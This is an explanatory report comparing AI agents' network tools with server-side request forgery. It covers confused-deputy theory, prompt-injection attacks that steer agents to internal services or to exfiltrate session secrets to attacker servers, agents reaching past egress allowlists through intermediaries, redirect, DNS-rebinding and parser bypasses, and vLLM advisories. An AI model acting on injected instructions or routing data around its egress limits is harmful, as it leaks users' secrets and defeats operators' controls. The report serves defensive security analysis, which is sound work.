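# AI Agents, Their Tools and Server-Side Request Forgery: What Web Security Research Says About Controlling Where Agents Can Send Data

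## What is server-side request forgery, and why compare an agent's tools to it?

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a software flaw that lets someone direct a server's network requests to destinations its operator did not intend. Security researchers have studied it in web applications for more than a decade. It now matters for AI agents too, because agents rely on other programs to fetch pages, install software and call cloud services, and someone may be able to direct those programs' requests.

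### From a link preview to a forged request

A link preview shows how the fault arises. When a user pastes a web address into a chat program or a social network, the service's server downloads the page and picks out a title and an image to show under the user's message. The user's computer never contacts the page. This is a server-side request, a network request that a server makes on behalf of someone else.

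*Uses and Abuses of Server-Side Requests* (Pellegrino, Catakoglu and colleagues, 2016) describes a server-side request as an exchange between a client, a service and an external server. The client sends the service a message containing an address, and the service connects to the external server at that address. When the server replies, the service passes back either the reply or something made from it, such as a thumbnail. Online calendars, web mail, image editors and some login protocols work this way. Having the user's browser fetch the data instead is often impractical because browsers restrict what a page from one site may read from another. In some login protocols, it would also expose secret keys.

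A server's position on the network affects what it can reach. A company's web server often stands behind the company's firewall, next to databases, administration pages and other services that the public cannot contact. Suppose the preview function accepts any address, and a user submits the address of one of those internal machines. The server makes the request, and the firewall does not stop it because the traffic starts inside the network. The reply may then come back to the user as a preview. The user has reached the internal machine through the server without gaining any new permission.

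In *SSRF vs. Developers*, Wessels, Koch and colleagues (2024) classify a server-side request as SSRF when user input can influence it beyond what the developer envisioned. They add that the damage depends on the deployment, including the network layout and host configuration. The same preview code might expose very little on an isolated machine but a great deal in a cloud, where a machine can get its own settings and temporary credentials from a local address called a metadata endpoint.

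The standard definition of server-side request forgery is MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws. It covers a web server that receives an address from another component and retrieves the contents, but does not "sufficiently ensure that the request is being sent to the expected destination". The definition therefore assumes an expected destination, which is easy to identify for a tool with one narrow job but harder for a tool that can send requests anywhere.

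SSRF was on the catalogue's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses every year from 2021 to 2025. In the October 2026 version of the entry, MITRE rates it "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology and lists its prevalence in web servers as undetermined. MITRE gives no figures for the AI rating, so it is better read as a warning than as a measurement of how common SSRF is in AI systems.

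### The confused deputy

MITRE classifies SSRF as a type of confused deputy, a broader and older weakness in which a program with legitimate authority is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same protected directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

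Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. A rule against naming files in other directories would have blocked useful work, while one that covered only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed and needed extending for every new file. The code was correct when it was written and became unsafe only when the operators gave the compiler the extra permission. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which applied to a given file. He favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a reference that the user had supplied and was entitled to supply.

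The link preview has the same structure. The user supplies a name (a web address), and the server opens it with its own authority (its place on the network).

Forwarding requests for other people is often perfectly legitimate, so the catalogue needs some way to separate a proxy from a vulnerability. GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, a copy of the catalogue's entry in a public vulnerability database, gives three conditions that must hold together:

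- The intermediary has a different level of access from the party that asks.
- That party cannot make the request to the target directly.
- That party can create a request that the intermediary does not explicitly intend to forward.

The last condition covers both requests to an unexpected host and requests to an allowed service with disallowed contents. The second kind is important when considering how data leaves a network.

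### Agents, their tools and the limits on them

A large language model by itself produces text. An AI agent is a system in which that text can also trigger actions. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes a structured request for a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses the result to decide on the next step. A tool is any function the model can call in this way, for example to search the web or read a file. A tool that retrieves the content of a web address is called a fetcher.

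An intermediary is any program that makes network requests for an agent. Fetchers, cloud services, model servers and package caches are all intermediaries. A package cache is an internal server that downloads and stores software packages so that other machines don't have to contact public registries.

Egress is network traffic that leaves an environment. Operators control it because an agent that works with private documents, passwords or source code can also send them somewhere their owner has not authorised, which is called exfiltration. A common control is an allowlist, which lists the destinations the agent may contact and refuses all others. (A denylist refuses only the destinations on it.) But the allowlist may include an intermediary that opens further connections of its own. Those connections follow whatever rules apply to the intermediary, even though the agent's environment opens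 only permitted connections.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a kind of manipulation that older software did not face, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. In this indirect form of the attack, the attacker never touches the system and only writes something it will later process. The attack works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in separation between them, and predicts what comes next.

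AI assistants also use link previews. According to Lan and colleagues, many of them automatically fetch any address a user mentions and place the page's title, description and text alongside the user's instructions. As with a conventional preview, the user might abuse the server, but the page can also influence what the agent does next, including which address it contacts.

### Three arrangements

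People who compare agents with SSRF may mean any of at least three situations, which differ in who makes the request, which program is the deputy, which boundary fails and what is at stake. In two of them, which this report calls inward steering and outward steering, an outsider manipulates the agent. A third is transitive access, the established term for access that a workload lacks itself but gains through a service it can reach.

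| Arrangement | Requester | Deputy | Boundary | Asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inward steering | An outsider who can get text to the agent | The agent together with its fetcher | The firewall or local-only setting that keeps outsiders away from internal services | Internal services and their records |
| Outward steering | The author of material the agent reads | The agent, which holds private data and can use the network | The limit, if any, on where the agent may send that data | Secrets, conversations and instructions in the agent's session |
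| Transitive access | The agent itself, or code it runs | An intermediary with wider network access | The egress allowlist around the agent | Data inside the environment, and outside systems the agent should not reach |

**Inward steering** is the closest to classic server-side request forgery. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tests it on a purpose-built assistant that answers questions about concerts and has a single tool, which retrieves whatever address the model gives it. An administrative service on the same machine answers only local requests. The outsider has no credentials and can only send chat messages and add text to an event's record. If the outsider gets the model to pass an internal address to the tool, the tool retrieves it.

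All three of the catalogue's conditions hold. The application can reach the administrative service, the outsider cannot, and the concert tool was not meant to open administration pages. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore locate the flaw in the application. They say the model usually only carries an attacker's influence to a component that already trusted its input too much, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

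They deliberately left address checks out of their application, and they present SSRF as a scenario constructed by analogy with other kinds of documented attacks. But real cases exist. MITRE's observed examples of SSRF include a framework for integrating language models in which prompt injection could force the service to retrieve data from an arbitrary address. MITRE also lists a language-model toolkit that accepted arbitrary addresses for images. Attackers exploited this flaw in April 2026 to probe for open network services. MITRE doesn't mention prompt injection in the toolkit's entry, so this looks like ordinary SSRF in AI software.

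**Outward steering** sends data the other way. In the attack that Lan and colleagues study, the attacker controls a web page but has no access to the agent's infrastructure, its system prompt or the user's history. When the agent reads the page, the text leads it to contact the attacker's server and include private material in the request. Their experiments show that this can succeed most of the time, though they tested only one small model under conditions that favoured the attacker.

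The catalogue's conditions fit this case less well. The agent does have access that the outsider lacks, because it can see the private material. But outsiders can contact their own servers, so the condition about a target they cannot reach fails if read literally. The case fits only if the data is treated as the target, which relies on the wording about disallowed contents. That reading is defensible, though it departs somewhat from the link preview.

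In **transitive access**, the agent is the restricted party, and it uses an intermediary to reach places it cannot reach itself, so no outsider is needed. Intel engineers contributed a hardware example to the confused-deputy entry, which GCVE reproduces. A chip has a microcontroller that runs the least trusted code and a protected block that holds design secrets. Access rules stop the microcontroller from reading the block, but they allow another controller to read it because that controller's normal work is copying data between components. When the microcontroller requests a copy of the secrets, the controller starts a new transaction under its own identity, and the access rules allow it.

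The fix is to forward the request under the identity of the code that started it, so that the rules apply to the real requester. The problem is much the same when an agent replaces the microcontroller and a package cache replaces the copying controller. The agent may use the wider access without any hostile purpose, because a task calls for a download.

In both kinds of steering, the agent is the deputy, so a model that better resists injected instructions makes the attack less likely. Under transitive access, the agent is the requester that the boundary is meant to contain, so the safeguard should not depend on the agent's good behaviour. The deputy in that case is usually conventional software, which its operator can program to enforce the agent's limits.

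### Where the comparison strains

Classic SSRF usually targets internal systems. Pellegrino and colleagues trace the early threat model, in which an attacker on the internet targets a system behind a firewall, to the researcher Alexander Polyakov and his co-authors. Many defences are based on that model, including refusing requests to private network addresses. This helps protect internal systems but doesn't stop a request to a stranger's public web server. A control at the edge of the network has the opposite gap. It can't stop a fetcher from requesting an administration page on the same machine, because that request never crosses the edge.

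The contrast is not absolute. Wessels and colleagues point out that an attacker can also use a vulnerable server to attack public systems while hiding behind its identity. Even then, the attacker wants the server's network position or reputation, whereas in outward steering the attacker wants the data the agent holds.

Deciding which destinations a product should expect to contact is harder. When developers know the hosts in advance, MITRE recommends an allowlist. When a product must be able to reach arbitrary addresses, MITRE instead suggests a denylist of private addresses and internal names. It rates denylists as moderately effective and warns that attackers can often bypass them, but adds that they may be the strongest option available. Link previews fall into this second group because, as Wessels and colleagues observe, they take addresses from users by design.

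An agent's general-purpose fetcher belongs there too. It is meant to open pages that nobody listed beforehand, so an unfamiliar website is an expected destination. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "the tool behaves as designed". They see the hard part as telling whether a request comes from the user's intent or from injected text. The address alone is often not enough to tell, because the user and a hostile page could both ask for the same site.

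Natural language also makes the flaw harder to trace in an agent. In classic SSRF, an attacker sets a parameter that a developer can follow through the code. MITRE rates automated code analysis, which traces data from an input to the function that makes the request, highly for finding the flaw. In an agent, that path runs through the model, and any sentence in the session might influence any argument of any tool, so the analysis can rule out few connections between inputs and requests.

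Lan and colleagues conclude that the agent version of the attack is more powerful than the original, because an attacker needs no knowledge of particular programming interfaces and the same instruction can work across different tools. They may well be right, but their evidence is narrower than the claim. Their sample instruction gives the full address where the secret will be collected and marks where in that address the secret goes, so the model only has to fill it in and make the call. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise state that in all their scenarios the attacker supplies the target address and the model relays it. Both papers are good evidence that models will contact a destination written into text they read, but neither shows a model working out a harmful destination from a vague request.

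Web security research also includes a warning about this kind of analogy. David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be cured. In SQL injection, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the input as a command. No equivalent exists for language models. Training them to favour genuine instructions, marking untrusted text and screening for known attacks all lower the risk without removing it. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

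The same caution applies to SSRF. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but no one yet knows how to fix a model in that sense. Adding a careful address check to an agent's fetcher fixes the fetcher but leaves the agent as easy to mislead as before.

The best reason for making the comparison is that the model will sometimes be fooled. David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that do not involve a model and that constrain what the system can do. The code that opens a network connection for an agent is ordinary software of that kind, and SSRF research is about how such code interprets an address, where it may connect and whose authority it uses. Very little of that depends on whether a person, a web form or a language model chose the address.

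### Is it forgery, or misuse of a working tool?

Lan and colleagues propose the term "LLM-mediated SSRF", where LLM stands for large language model. The main argument for the term is that the outcome is the same as in SSRF. An attacker who lacks the necessary access gets a trusted system to send a request that serves the attacker and that the operator did not intend. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use a similar name for their own version, and MITRE describes the integration-framework case as prompt injection "essentially providing SSRF". The name may also prompt web developers, who already know SSRF, to look for familiar weaknesses in a new kind of product.

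One objection is that a forged request has to break a rule about where requests may go. If an operator installs a tool to fetch pages from the open web, a request for one of those pages breaks no such rule. On this view, the agent has misused a working tool.

OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking web application risks, has a separate category for such cases. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Steering an agent's unrestricted fetch tool to an outside address fits that description closely.

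The definition of SSRF was disputed before AI agents existed. Pellegrino and colleagues thought the catalogue's entry was misnamed. They preferred to call the flaws it covers improper validation of addresses, which they treated as one group within a wider family of forgeries. They also described a separate flaw, in which a service acts as an intermediary and fails to enforce a security policy that would have applied if the two sides had communicated directly. They had web browsers in mind. For example, a page can evade a browser's list of dangerous sites by arriving through a reputable service. The description still fits transitive access fairly well, because an egress policy applies to the agent but the intermediary doesn't enforce it.

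The official catalogues do not settle the matter. They list the integration-framework case as a chain of two weaknesses, prompt injection followed by SSRF, but do not name the combination. According to a note in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the separate entry for prompt injection, indirect injection may have a different root cause, so even the first weakness in such a chain can be uncertain. The term "confused deputy" avoids this dispute but is less precise. A note in the text that GCVE reproduces acknowledges that one could argue most vulnerabilities requiring an active attacker fit the term.

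The most useful test for SSRF is whether the tool was meant to reach a defined set of destinations and its code failed to enforce that limit. The concert assistant meets this test because its tool was built to retrieve event data but accepted any address, and checking the address is the right fix. The term does not fit an agent that holds secrets and has a tool for fetching pages from the open web. Calling that SSRF leads developers to look for a missing address check, but the address alone cannot show whether a request came from the user or a hostile page. Developers would do better to narrow the tool's destinations or keep secrets out of any session that reads untrusted pages.

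Transitive access may or may not involve an SSRF flaw. If a package cache is meant to serve packages from certain registries and someone can direct it elsewhere, the cache has an SSRF flaw and its maintainers should fix it. If the intermediary does only what its documentation describes, it may have no flaw to fix. The mistake is then in the allowlist, because an operator listed the service as a single destination when it gives access to many.

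## Which kinds of request forgery have been documented, and which matter for agents?

Wessels and colleagues sort the documented attacks into six classes. They began with the attacks that Pellegrino and colleagues had described, searched later research and practitioners' guides, and added attacks on server-side browsers. Most of the classes let an outsider make a server send requests to internal systems. Origin laundering is closer to transitive access and is the most relevant class for an agent with an egress allowlist.

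| Class | What the server must do | What the requester gains | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of local resources | Reach an internal service and pass back its reply | Records, settings or credentials | Inward steering |
| Network reconnaissance | Contact chosen addresses and reveal, if only by timing, how each attempt went | A map of the machines and services behind a firewall | Inward steering |
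| Bridging between protocols | Accept addresses for protocols other than the web's | A way to send data to non-web services | Inward steering |
| Attack on a server-side browser | Open chosen pages in a full browser with a known flaw | Control of the browser and perhaps of the machine | Inward steering |
| Denial of service | Send or process much more data than the requester does | An overloaded or blocked service | Any of the three |
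| Origin laundering | Return another site's content under its own address | A way past checks that cover only the first address | Transitive access |

### Reaching inside the network

In the best-known form of SSRF, a server leaks local resources, for example by showing an internal page in a link preview. In a cloud, the attacker often targets the metadata endpoint.

SSRF has been publicly documented in AI products and agent tools. In *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, Li and Wang (2026) tested products that open web pages on their own servers. They used SSRF to reach one product's metadata endpoint. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. One of these MCP servers, which processed documents, had a fetcher that accepted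 any address, including that of a metadata endpoint. The fix was an allowlist of approved domains.

The fault can also be in the agent's own software. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes agent software that fetches addresses supplied by a tool server while setting up a login. A malicious server could supply an internal address, which the software would then request from inside the user's network. This attack doesn't require prompt injection, because the address need not pass through the model.

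Network reconnaissance requires less from the server. The requester submits internal addresses and uses the replies, error messages or delays to work out which machines exist and what they run. Pellegrino and colleagues built an automated tester and ran it on 68 popular services that accept addresses from users, including social networks, news readers and image editors. Of these, 61 revealed information about whether a machine was online, and 53 about whether a given port (a numbered entry point for a service) was open. Only 14 had none of the flaws in the study's classification.

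The April 2026 attacks on a language-model toolkit are a public case of reconnaissance in AI software.

### Exploiting the program that makes the request

Bridging exploits the older protocols that many request libraries support alongside web protocols. Some of these older protocols are so simple that part of an address reaches the destination as raw data. An attacker can then use a function meant to fetch web pages to send commands to a mail server or another non-web service. A related form uses file addresses to read the server's own files.

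Few of the 68 services accepted such protocols directly, but redirects got past the checks of several more. Wessels and colleagues found that three common PHP functions accept non-web protocols by default. An agent's fetcher is exposed in the same way if it uses a permissive library. The usual fix is to allow only HTTP and HTTPS. Padilla's SSRF tests used only web addresses, so they don't show how common bridging is among agent tools.

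Request forgery can cause denial of service in several ways. If a server sends out more requests or data than it receives, an attacker can use a small message to put a heavy load on another system. An attacker can also make a server download something so large that the server fails, or get a reputable service to relay malicious content and then report this to a blocklist operator, who blocks the service. Pellegrino and colleagues did not carry out these attacks, for ethical reasons, but they confirmed that real services had the features needed to overload others.

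An agent may make many tool calls in response to one instruction, so it could amplify traffic in any of the three arrangements. Limiting request rates and reply sizes reduces the risk. Padilla left denial of service out of the tests on ethical grounds, so the survey has no figures for it.

The best-documented cases involving agents are attacks on server-side browsers. Many sites work properly only in a browser that runs their scripts, so some services open pages in a full browser on the server. If that browser has a known flaw, a malicious page can exploit it and run the attacker's code there. Musch, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) found in *Server-Side Browsers* that most of the server-side browsers they discovered had not been updated for more than six months. Publicly available exploits worked against over 60% of the implementations.

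Four years later, Li and Wang found the same problem in several AI products, which together serve more than a billion users. The four cases they describe in detail all involved an outdated browser, and in three of them they gained control of the server. In the fourth, the browser was running in a sandbox that isolated it from the rest of the machine, but they still reached the metadata endpoint.

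They attribute the weakness partly to routine operations. Some teams turn the sandbox off because the browser won't start in a container without extra permissions, and some keep old versions to avoid changes in how pages appear. One product also had an undocumented background crawler, which an operator who secured only the known fetcher would have missed. The crawler visited an address three days after the visible part of the product had refused to.

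These attacks begin as inward steering, but they can end with the attacker's code running inside the intermediary. Address checks in the same program then offer little protection, and only limits outside it remain, such as the sandbox and network rules.

### Origin laundering

Origin laundering makes one site's content appear to come from another. Browsers protect users partly by checking addresses against lists of known phishing sites. If a reputable service fetches any page on request and returns it under its own address, a user who follows a link to that service may receive a phishing page, because the browser checks only the service's address. Pellegrino and colleagues used two real services to load known malicious pages without triggering the phishing protection in the Chrome and Firefox versions of the time.

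This class is the closest of the six to transitive access, because an intermediary makes the real connection without applying the requester's rule about destinations.

The comparison has limits. In the original attack, the victim is the person using the browser, whereas under transitive access the requester gets what it asked for and the operator's network policy fails. A phishing list also deals only with incoming content, while an egress allowlist is meant to stop private data from leaving. A relay can undermine both the list and the allowlist because it sends a request out before it returns anything.

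With an allowlist, an operator can check a finite set of approved services for relays, which are services that make requests for other people. A blocklist fails against any relay that nobody has listed, and the internet has a great many of them.

Li and Wang report two cases that come close to origin laundering. In one, an AI search product allowed its browser to open only a preset list of trusted sites, but a site on the list forwarded visitors to outside pages. This was a redirect rather than origin laundering, because the product's browser connected to the outside page itself. Pellegrino and colleagues also distinguish redirects from connections made by another server. A browser can detect a redirect and check the new address, but it cannot detect the other server's connections.

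The other case fits better. In it, one feature of an AI product republished outside content on the product's own domain, and another feature had that domain on its allowlist. Checking the destination of every connection would not have helped, because the domain was approved. An allowlist entry for a domain covers everything the domain serves, including material strangers put there.

In both cases, an outsider manipulated the product. These cases are good evidence that allowlists in AI products can fail this way, but they don't show how often an agent would use a relay while doing its own work.

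Web services can make laundering harder by wrapping the fetched content in a data format or marking it as a download, so that browsers don't display it as a page. Pellegrino and colleagues showed that a script could still unwrap the content. These measures would probably be even less effective with an agent, since a program can read wrapped text without displaying it. As a more direct fix, Pellegrino and colleagues suggest that services check addresses against the phishing lists browsers use. For an agent, the intermediary service would check them against the agent's own allowlist.

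### Full and blind requests

In full SSRF, the requester sees the reply, while in blind SSRF the server makes the request but returns none of the content. Sourcery's *PHP Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* notes that differences in timing and error messages can still reveal something about the target of a blind request.

Padilla's document-processing case relied on timing. The tool took 11.9 seconds to respond when directed to the metadata endpoint and 0.3 seconds for a baseline address. Padilla retrieved no content, but concluded that the server could reach the endpoint and, by implication, that its credentials were accessible. The delay is good evidence that the server attempted a connection, but a connection that hung and then failed could take as long, so the timing alone doesn't establish that anyone could have obtained credentials.

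For agents, the more serious problem is that the request itself carries information. It contains an address and often parameters and a body, which whoever runs the destination server can record. The classification by Pellegrino and colleagues therefore separates control over a request's destination from control over its content. It also has a separate category for control over the response.

In classic SSRF, the attacker usually writes the important parts of the request, so they learn little from having it sent to their own server. In outward steering, the agent supplies the content, so any private data in it has leaked as soon as the request arrives, even if no reply comes back.

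None of the six classes describes outward steering well, because they mostly concern what a server can reach, return or be made to do, not what its requests might disclose. Hiding replies helps prevent attackers from reading an internal page through the server, but it doesn't protect secrets that the agent has already put in an outgoing request.

### How common is SSRF in web applications?

Wessels and colleagues carried out the largest study of SSRF described here. In July 2023, they began downloading projects written in PHP, a language widely used for web applications, from the code-hosting site GitHub. All had at least 26 stars, which users give to projects they like. The researchers then used Surfer, a program they had written, to trace data through the source code from user input to functions that make network requests. The numbers narrowed as follows:

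- They downloaded 30,870 projects. A text search found functions able to make server-side requests in 15,308 of them, or 49.6%.
- Surfer successfully analysed 27,078 projects.
- It found at least one suspicious flow of data into such a function in 1,040 projects.
- In 141 projects, user input went directly into the request and controlled a significant part of the address. These projects contained 237 flows, which the researchers examined by hand.

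Of the 237 flows, 158 were in real applications, 71 were in hacking tools (including programs made deliberately vulnerable for training), and 8 were in tests or examples. Among the 158, the researchers rated 39 as trivially exploitable and dismissed 18 as false positives. Closer analysis of the remaining 101 showed that an attacker could choose the host in 65. Together with the 39 trivially exploitable flows, this makes 104 in which an attacker could direct the request, about two thirds of those in real applications.

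Only two applications, with three flows between them, had a proper defence, and both used an allowlist. The researchers judged 14 attempts at validation to be broken. A safe denylist has to check which IP address a hostname resolves to, and no application did this. Request libraries with built-in SSRF defences existed, but a separate search found only four projects that used one. A maintainer of one such library had written one of the four.

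Wessels and colleagues conclude that the great majority of the 237 flows were vulnerable. The 141 projects make up only about 0.5% of the PHP projects that Surfer analysed, so the flaw was uncommon overall, but developers who let users choose an address almost never defended against it properly.

The true numbers are probably higher, because Surfer looked for only 15 request functions, failed on some very complex projects and did not cover input that an application stores and uses later. But the researchers assumed that an attacker could log in wherever a vulnerable feature required it, so some of the flaws would be harder to exploit in practice.

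Later work suggests what Surfer may have missed. *ARTEMIS* (Ji, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that also recognises request functions in third-party libraries. The researchers used a language model to help identify those functions and checked its answers by hand. On 250 PHP applications, the tool found 106 SSRF vulnerabilities, half of which came in through third-party libraries, and reported 15 false positives. Of the 106 vulnerabilities, 35 were new. Developers confirmed 24 of these, which received public vulnerability numbers.

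These results show that a search limited to a language's built-in functions can miss a large share of SSRF flaws. They can't be used to estimate how common SSRF is in PHP applications, because Ji and colleagues chose 55 of the 250 applications for their known SSRF flaws.

### From PHP to agent tools

The PHP research found that hardly any developers used the free defences available to them, even though the danger was well documented. There is little reason to expect agent tool developers to do better, since Padilla found that most MCP server authors were individual developers without an established process for handling security reports.

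The PHP figures are much weaker evidence of how common the flaw is in those tools. Some PHP functions open both local files and web addresses, so a developer can add a server-side request by accident. JavaScript and Python, which are common languages for MCP servers, usually keep these operations separate. Source code also doesn't show what a program can reach once it is installed. In an agent, text reaches the tool only through the model, so a flaw in the tool matters to an outsider only if text can lead the model to use that tool.

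*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested that last step. The system traces data from a tool's parameters to a dangerous function, then generates prompts to see whether an agent will call the tool and reach that function. It found and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities across 39,884 open-source MCP server repositories. That total includes command injection and path traversal (reading or changing files outside the intended folder), not just SSRF. Sun and colleagues also excluded tools that perform a dangerous operation by design, which might include general-purpose fetchers.

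Padilla gives the most direct figure, reporting SSRF findings on 29 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers (7%) in July 2026. This is an estimate that depends on signals such as response times and on one person's checking, and the sample leaves out MCP servers that run on users' own computers. *MCP-38* repeats an industry estimate of up to 30%, which is weaker evidence.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classifies 53 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, of which only 3 were SSRF. However, 40 of the 53 arose when a model called a tool, which is also when an agent's fetcher receives the address to fetch.

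None of these surveys measured transitive access. It depends on both the agent's allowlist and the intermediary's code, so researchers would have to examine them together.

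## Why is it not enough to check an address once?

A program that checks a web address only at the start may approve one destination and contact another. The address is a piece of text, and to connect to a particular machine the program has to interpret that text, look up the host name and perhaps follow a redirect. Each of these steps can change the destination.

Redirect chains, DNS rebinding and disagreement between parsers are well-known reasons that SSRF defences fail when they check an address only once. These problems affect agents' fetchers as well as older web applications.

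### From check to connection

A fetcher with a simple address check typically works as follows:

1. It picks the host name out of the address and compares it with a list of allowed or forbidden hosts.
2. It looks up the host name and gets one or more IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network.
3. It connects to one of those IP addresses and sends the request.
4. If the server replies with a redirect, it looks up the new host and sends another request.

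Parser disagreement occurs between the first two steps, when the code that makes the request extracts a different host name from the same text than the check did. DNS rebinding exploits the gap between an IP address check and the connection. A redirect chain takes effect at the end, because the fetcher in this example connects to the new host without repeating the check.

### Redirect chains

A redirect is a reply that tells the requester to go to another address, and a redirect chain is a series of them. Websites often use redirects, for example to send visitors to the encrypted version of a page or to its new location. Many request libraries follow them automatically, so the program that called the library may receive only the final page.

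Anyone who runs a public web server can make it redirect visitors to an internal address. A denylist checked against only the first address won't stop this. An allowlist is harder to get around, but it also fails if an approved site forwards visitors elsewhere, as happened with the AI search product that Li and Wang tested. Lan and colleagues also included redirects in some of their experiments on agents.

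Wessels and colleagues give two accepted fixes, refusing all redirects or repeating the check for each new address. Developers have to choose one deliberately, because the default is often unsafe. The PHP function used in 85 of the 158 application flows in their study follows redirects unless the developer turns them off. Only four flows changed their function's redirect behaviour, all by disabling redirects.

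Refusing redirects is simple but breaks many ordinary links, including shortened links and old addresses of pages that have moved. It suits a tool that calls a few fixed services better than one that reads the open web. Repeating the check at each redirect keeps those links working but takes more code. The fetcher has to stop the library from following redirects automatically, check each new address before requesting it, and limit how many redirects it follows.

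With an allowlist, the operator also has to approve every host in the chain. A download link on one domain may lead to a file on a second domain, whose address the user never sees. Each added domain makes the tool more useful but gives the agent another place to send data.

### DNS rebinding

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into IP addresses. The owner of a domain controls the answers and can ask other machines to cache them only briefly. In DNS rebinding, the owner supplies a harmless public address when the fetcher checks the name and an internal address when the fetcher looks the name up again to connect. Checking the text of the host name a second time would not help, because the name stays the same.

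IP pinning closes this gap by having the fetcher resolve the name once, check the resulting IP address and connect only to that address. Wessels and colleagues call it the only reliable defence for local resources that doesn't unduly restrict what a server-side request can do. A check inside the connection code can have the same effect if it examines the address the program is about to connect to. The PHP framework Symfony offers a request client that checks for internal addresses after the DNS lookup.

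WordPress, a widely used publishing system, shows how a defence can miss both redirects and rebinding. It provides request functions with "safe" in their names, and its documentation says they protect against redirection and request forgery. When Wessels and colleagues tested the functions, all but one followed a redirect. The functions were also meant to exclude internal IP addresses, but they did not pin the address they had checked, which left them open to rebinding. When the researchers reported the rebinding flaw, WordPress closed the report as a duplicate of one from 2017.

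Pinning is harder to build than a text check. The fetcher has to connect to a chosen IP address while still using the original host name to verify the site's security certificate. It may also be unable to try the site's other addresses when one is down, unless it checks those too. Websites change their IP addresses, so a pin should last for only one request.

Pinning also depends on a good rule about which IP addresses to refuse. Wessels and colleagues note that developers often can't know where their software will run. A rule that blocks the usual local addresses may miss a cloud's metadata endpoint. A stricter rule may block internal services that the application needs, and the researchers report that this made a proposal to intercept every network call at the operating system level impractical.

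Rebinding mainly threatens denylists, because anyone can register a new domain that no denylist mentions and then change its DNS answers. To exploit an allowlist this way, an attacker would need to control the DNS records of an approved domain. Pinning therefore matters most for general-purpose fetchers, which have to accept unfamiliar names.

### Disagreement between parsers

A parser is code that splits an address into parts such as the protocol, host name, port and path. Two parsers can identify different host names in the same address, especially when an address is malformed, because they differ on where the host name begins or ends. If the check and the request library use different parsers, an attacker can write an address that the check reads as an approved host and the library reads as a different one.

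Wessels and colleagues found a simple version of this flaw in an open-source search engine that fetched images from a short list of trusted sites. Its developers had written their own function to extract the domain instead of using PHP's built-in parser. An attacker could get the function to return an approved domain, which passed the allowlist check, while choosing the protocol, host and port of the actual request.

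The accepted fix is to use one well-established, hardened parser for both the check and the request. A developer can parse the address once, check the host name and build the outgoing request from the same parsed parts. If the request library has to parse the address itself, the check should use that library's parser.

A strict parser will reject some malformed addresses that open normally in a browser, so a few working links will fail. The repair also ties the check to a particular request library. A developer who later switches libraries can bring the flaw back without changing the check.

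### The vLLM advisories

Security advisories for vLLM show how hard it is to apply one rule consistently. vLLM is an open-source model server, a program that runs a language model and answers requests to it. Some models it runs accept images, audio or video, and users can supply a web address instead of a file. vLLM then downloads the file itself, which makes it an intermediary.

Between October 2025 and August 2026, the project had at least five advisories for SSRF in this kind of download. Each has a CVE number, an identifier from a public list of known vulnerabilities.

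| Published | Advisory | What went wrong | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | CVE-2025-6242 | The media fetcher had no adequate limits on hosts | 0.11.0 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2026-24779 | The host check and the request used different parsers | 0.14.1 |
| March 2026 | CVE-2026-25960 | The repaired check still disagreed with a second request library | Apparently 0.17.0 |
| April 2026 | CVE-2026-34753 | The batch runner did not use the allowlist | 0.19.0 |
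| August 2026 | CVE-2026-73560 | The code for one model skipped the protected fetcher | 0.26.0 |

The first flaw was that vLLM's shared media fetcher restricted which local files it would open but accepted any network host. This was dangerous in a cluster, where many programs communicate over an internal network. According to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, an attacker could have made vLLM send false load figures to a management service, which might then make bad scaling decisions or even shut the system down.

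The fix added an allowlist of domains from which vLLM may download media, but operators have to turn it on. In vLLM's June 2026 source code, an empty list permits every host, so an operator who upgraded without setting the option would have gained no restriction on hosts.

vLLM has a separate setting for redirects, and its *Environment Variables*, the reference for version 0.13.0, shows that the server followed them by default. In the June code, the fetcher checks only the original host against the list before passing the request on. vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, recommended in September 2026 that they consider turning redirects off, because a redirect could bypass the domain restrictions.

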